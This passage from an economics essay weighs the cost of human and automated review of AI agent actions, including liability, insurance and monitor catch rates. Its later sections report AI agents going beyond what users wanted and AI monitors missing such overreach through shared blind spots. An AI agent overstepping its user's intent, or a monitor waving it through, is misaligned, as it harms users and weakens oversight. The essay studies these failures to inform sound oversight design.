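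Competition also pushes firms to buy less review. If the computing for an action costs $0.02 and a review costs $0.50, a firm that reviews the action spends 26 times as much as a rival that doesn't. If the computing cost falls to $0.002, the firm spends 251 times as much. Customers who can't tell reviewed work from unreviewed work will tend to buy the cheaper kind, so Catalini and colleagues expect careful suppliers to lose business to careless ones.

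The price of computing doesn't appear in the break-even rule, so a review that paid for itself when an action cost $0.02 still does when the action costs $0.002. A falling price matters because it lets rivals undercut the firm by more and leads firms to run more agents. A firm that spends $1 million on computing gets 50 million actions at $0.02 each, and reviewing them all at $0.50 each costs $25 million. At $0.002 per action, it gets 500 million actions, and reviewing them all costs $250 million.

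### Whether agent actions are getting cheaper

The computing cost of a given piece of work has probably fallen fast. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined past prices with the number of tokens (the pieces of text that suppliers charge for) that models used on tests of science, mathematics and programming. From April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the best-value models, and about half as fast among all models. The programming tests are the closest to agent work, but their result is uncertain because it comes from just 19 models.

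Over the same period, the cost of running the most capable models rose threefold to eighteenfold a year, because they were larger and used more tokens for reasoning. Whether a firm's agent actions get cheaper therefore depends on whether it keeps using models of the same ability or always moves to the newest one.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices to estimate the price per token across the market, adjusted for the ability of the models on sale. This adjusted price fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Gundlach and colleagues found a much faster fall, but they tracked the best-value models rather than the whole market.

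A newer model may also use more tokens to do the same task, so the price per task can change differently from the price per token. Zhu tried to estimate the price per task, but the data couldn't distinguish a rise from a fall. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months. The November revision of the paper withdrew the first version's per-task result. Zhu's findings therefore neither confirm nor contradict the decline in Gundlach and colleagues' figures. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, but Zhu's data cover too few of the models behind that estimate to test it.

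The next table applies these rates for one year to an action that costs $0.02 and a review that costs $0.50. The row for Zhu assumes the number of tokens per action stays the same.

| Change over one year | Cost of the action | Review as a share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 cents | 96% |
| 40% fall (Zhu, per token) | 1.2 cents | 98% |
| Tenfold fall (Gundlach and colleagues, same performance) | 0.2 cents | 99.6% |
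| Threefold rise (Gundlach and colleagues, most capable models) | 6 cents | 89% |
| Eighteenfold rise (Gundlach and colleagues, most capable models) | 36 cents | 58% |

Review is more than half of the cost in every row. Computing is already cheap compared with a person's time, so Catalini and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on computing prices continuing to fall. Growth in the number of agent actions may matter more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If a firm's agent actions grew at that rate while its review staff stayed the same size, its review rate would fall in a year to 22% of its earlier level.

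Review can be most of the cost and still be affordable, especially when agents do long tasks. According to Redwood Research, frontier models do tasks at the limit of their ability, which they complete half of the time, for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. Suppose a person would charge $1,000 for such a task, the agent costs $30 and an hour's review costs $100. Review is then 77% of the cost of an attempt. If the reviewer recognises every failure and the agent needs two attempts on average, a good result costs $260, about a quarter of the human price. A firm in this position has a strong reason to pay for review, because failures are common and the firm bears their cost. The model's pessimistic prediction applies much better to rare harm to other people.

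### Liability, insurance and reputation

The obvious remedy for harm to people outside the firm is to make the firm pay for it. Catalini and colleagues favour strict liability, under which a firm pays for the damage its agents do even if nobody can show that it was careless. The firm then stands to lose more when its agents do damage, so it buys more review.

Liability works less well when the damage could exceed what the firm owns. Suppose one action in 10 million does $50 million of damage, an expected harm of $5 per action. A start-up with $1 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $0.10 per action. A $0.50 review with a 90% catch rate would prevent $4.50 of expected harm but save the start-up only $0.09.

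Compulsory insurance could solve this. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would have to charge about $5 per unreviewed action but only about $0.50 per reviewed one, so spending $0.50 to review an action would save the start-up $4.50 in premiums. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to compete by selling work with a guarantee, which they call "Liability-as-a-Service". They also expect the best reviewers to end up at a few large firms that can afford to offer these guarantees.

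The discount depends on the insurer knowing how good the review is. If it can't distinguish careful review from a nominal signature, it has to charge both customers the same, and the careful one gets nothing for the extra spending. Requiring canaries would help, because the insurer could then set the premium by the measured catch rate. A harder problem is that thousands of customers may run the same model, so one fault could produce claims from all of them in the same week, much as the San Francisco power cut triggered help requests from Waymo's cars all at once. The modest reserves that cover independent accidents would not cover that many simultaneous claims.

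Reputation can make firms pay for harm without a court. Harm to other organisations led OpenAI to search for further incidents at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. But reputation works only when someone discovers the harm and traces it to the firm. It should work best for a supplier with a few large customers who check their own records, and worst when the damage is small for each victim or takes years to appear. Catalini and colleagues also consider harm that takes years to appear the most expensive to verify.

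### AI checkers and shared blind spots

The other reply is that AI can do the checking for much less. An automated check that adds 20% to the cost of a two-cent action costs 0.4 cents. At the 89% catch rate of Anthropic's monitor, the check pays for itself if a harmful action would cost the firm more than about $45. Even at a 20% catch rate, that threshold is only $200, compared with $5,600 for a careful human review. Nearly any firm whose agents can do damage should therefore buy the automated check. It is less clear whether the firm should also keep its human reviewers.

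By the break-even rule, a good monitor makes human review harder to justify because it leaves fewer harmful actions to find. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the monitor stops 89% of them, about one in 91,000 of the actions it allows is harmful. If human reviewers catch 90% of those, a $0.50 review of each allowed action is worth its cost only if a harmful action would cause a loss of more than about $50,500. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that the monitor had allowed. At that rate, the loss would have to exceed $900,000.

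Catalini and colleagues object that these savings may be an illusion. If the agent and its checker have similar designs and were trained on similar data, the checker is likely to accept the agent's plausible mistakes. The firm would then see a high verifiable share while the agents' behaviour moved further from what people wanted. The model represents this effect with a penalty factor "much greater than 1". That value is assumed rather than estimated, so a firm can't use the model to work out how large the problem is.

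Some results from 2026 bear on the objection. In Anthropic's March tests of auto mode, in which one Claude model checks another, the monitor missed 5.7% of synthetic attempts to leak data but 17% of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, and the agent may well have made the same mistake. Two AI reviewers also missed an error in the Bun port, although a comment in the code marked the faulty value as a placeholder.

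This result is consistent with shared blind spots but doesn't prove them. Overreach may be harder to recognise than a data leak, and the sample was small. The monitor also stopped the other 83%, so a model can catch most of the serious mistakes of a closely related one. The 89% from Anthropic's later experiment can't settle the question, because researchers planted the dangerous commands, and shared blind spots would show up in commands that the agent itself judged reasonable.

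How much the overlap matters depends partly on the checker. A second copy of the same model gives little protection against mistakes that both copies make. A model from another developer would probably overlap less. A compiler or a mathematical proof checker doesn't share a language model's tendencies at all. Catalini and colleagues put tasks with such cheap, reliable checks among the safest to automate, even when nobody understands how the agent found its answer.

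A firm may drop human review that it should keep because it trusts the wrong catch rate. Suppose its monitor stops 89% of planted errors but only 50% of its agents' own mistakes, and a harmful action would cost it $20,000. Using the 89%, the firm calculates that human review is worth buying only if a harmful action would cost more than $50,500, so it cancels the review. The correct threshold is about $11,100, so careful human review would still have been worth buying. To avoid this error, the firm would have to test its monitor on mistakes its own agents have made, which means paying people to find some of them first.
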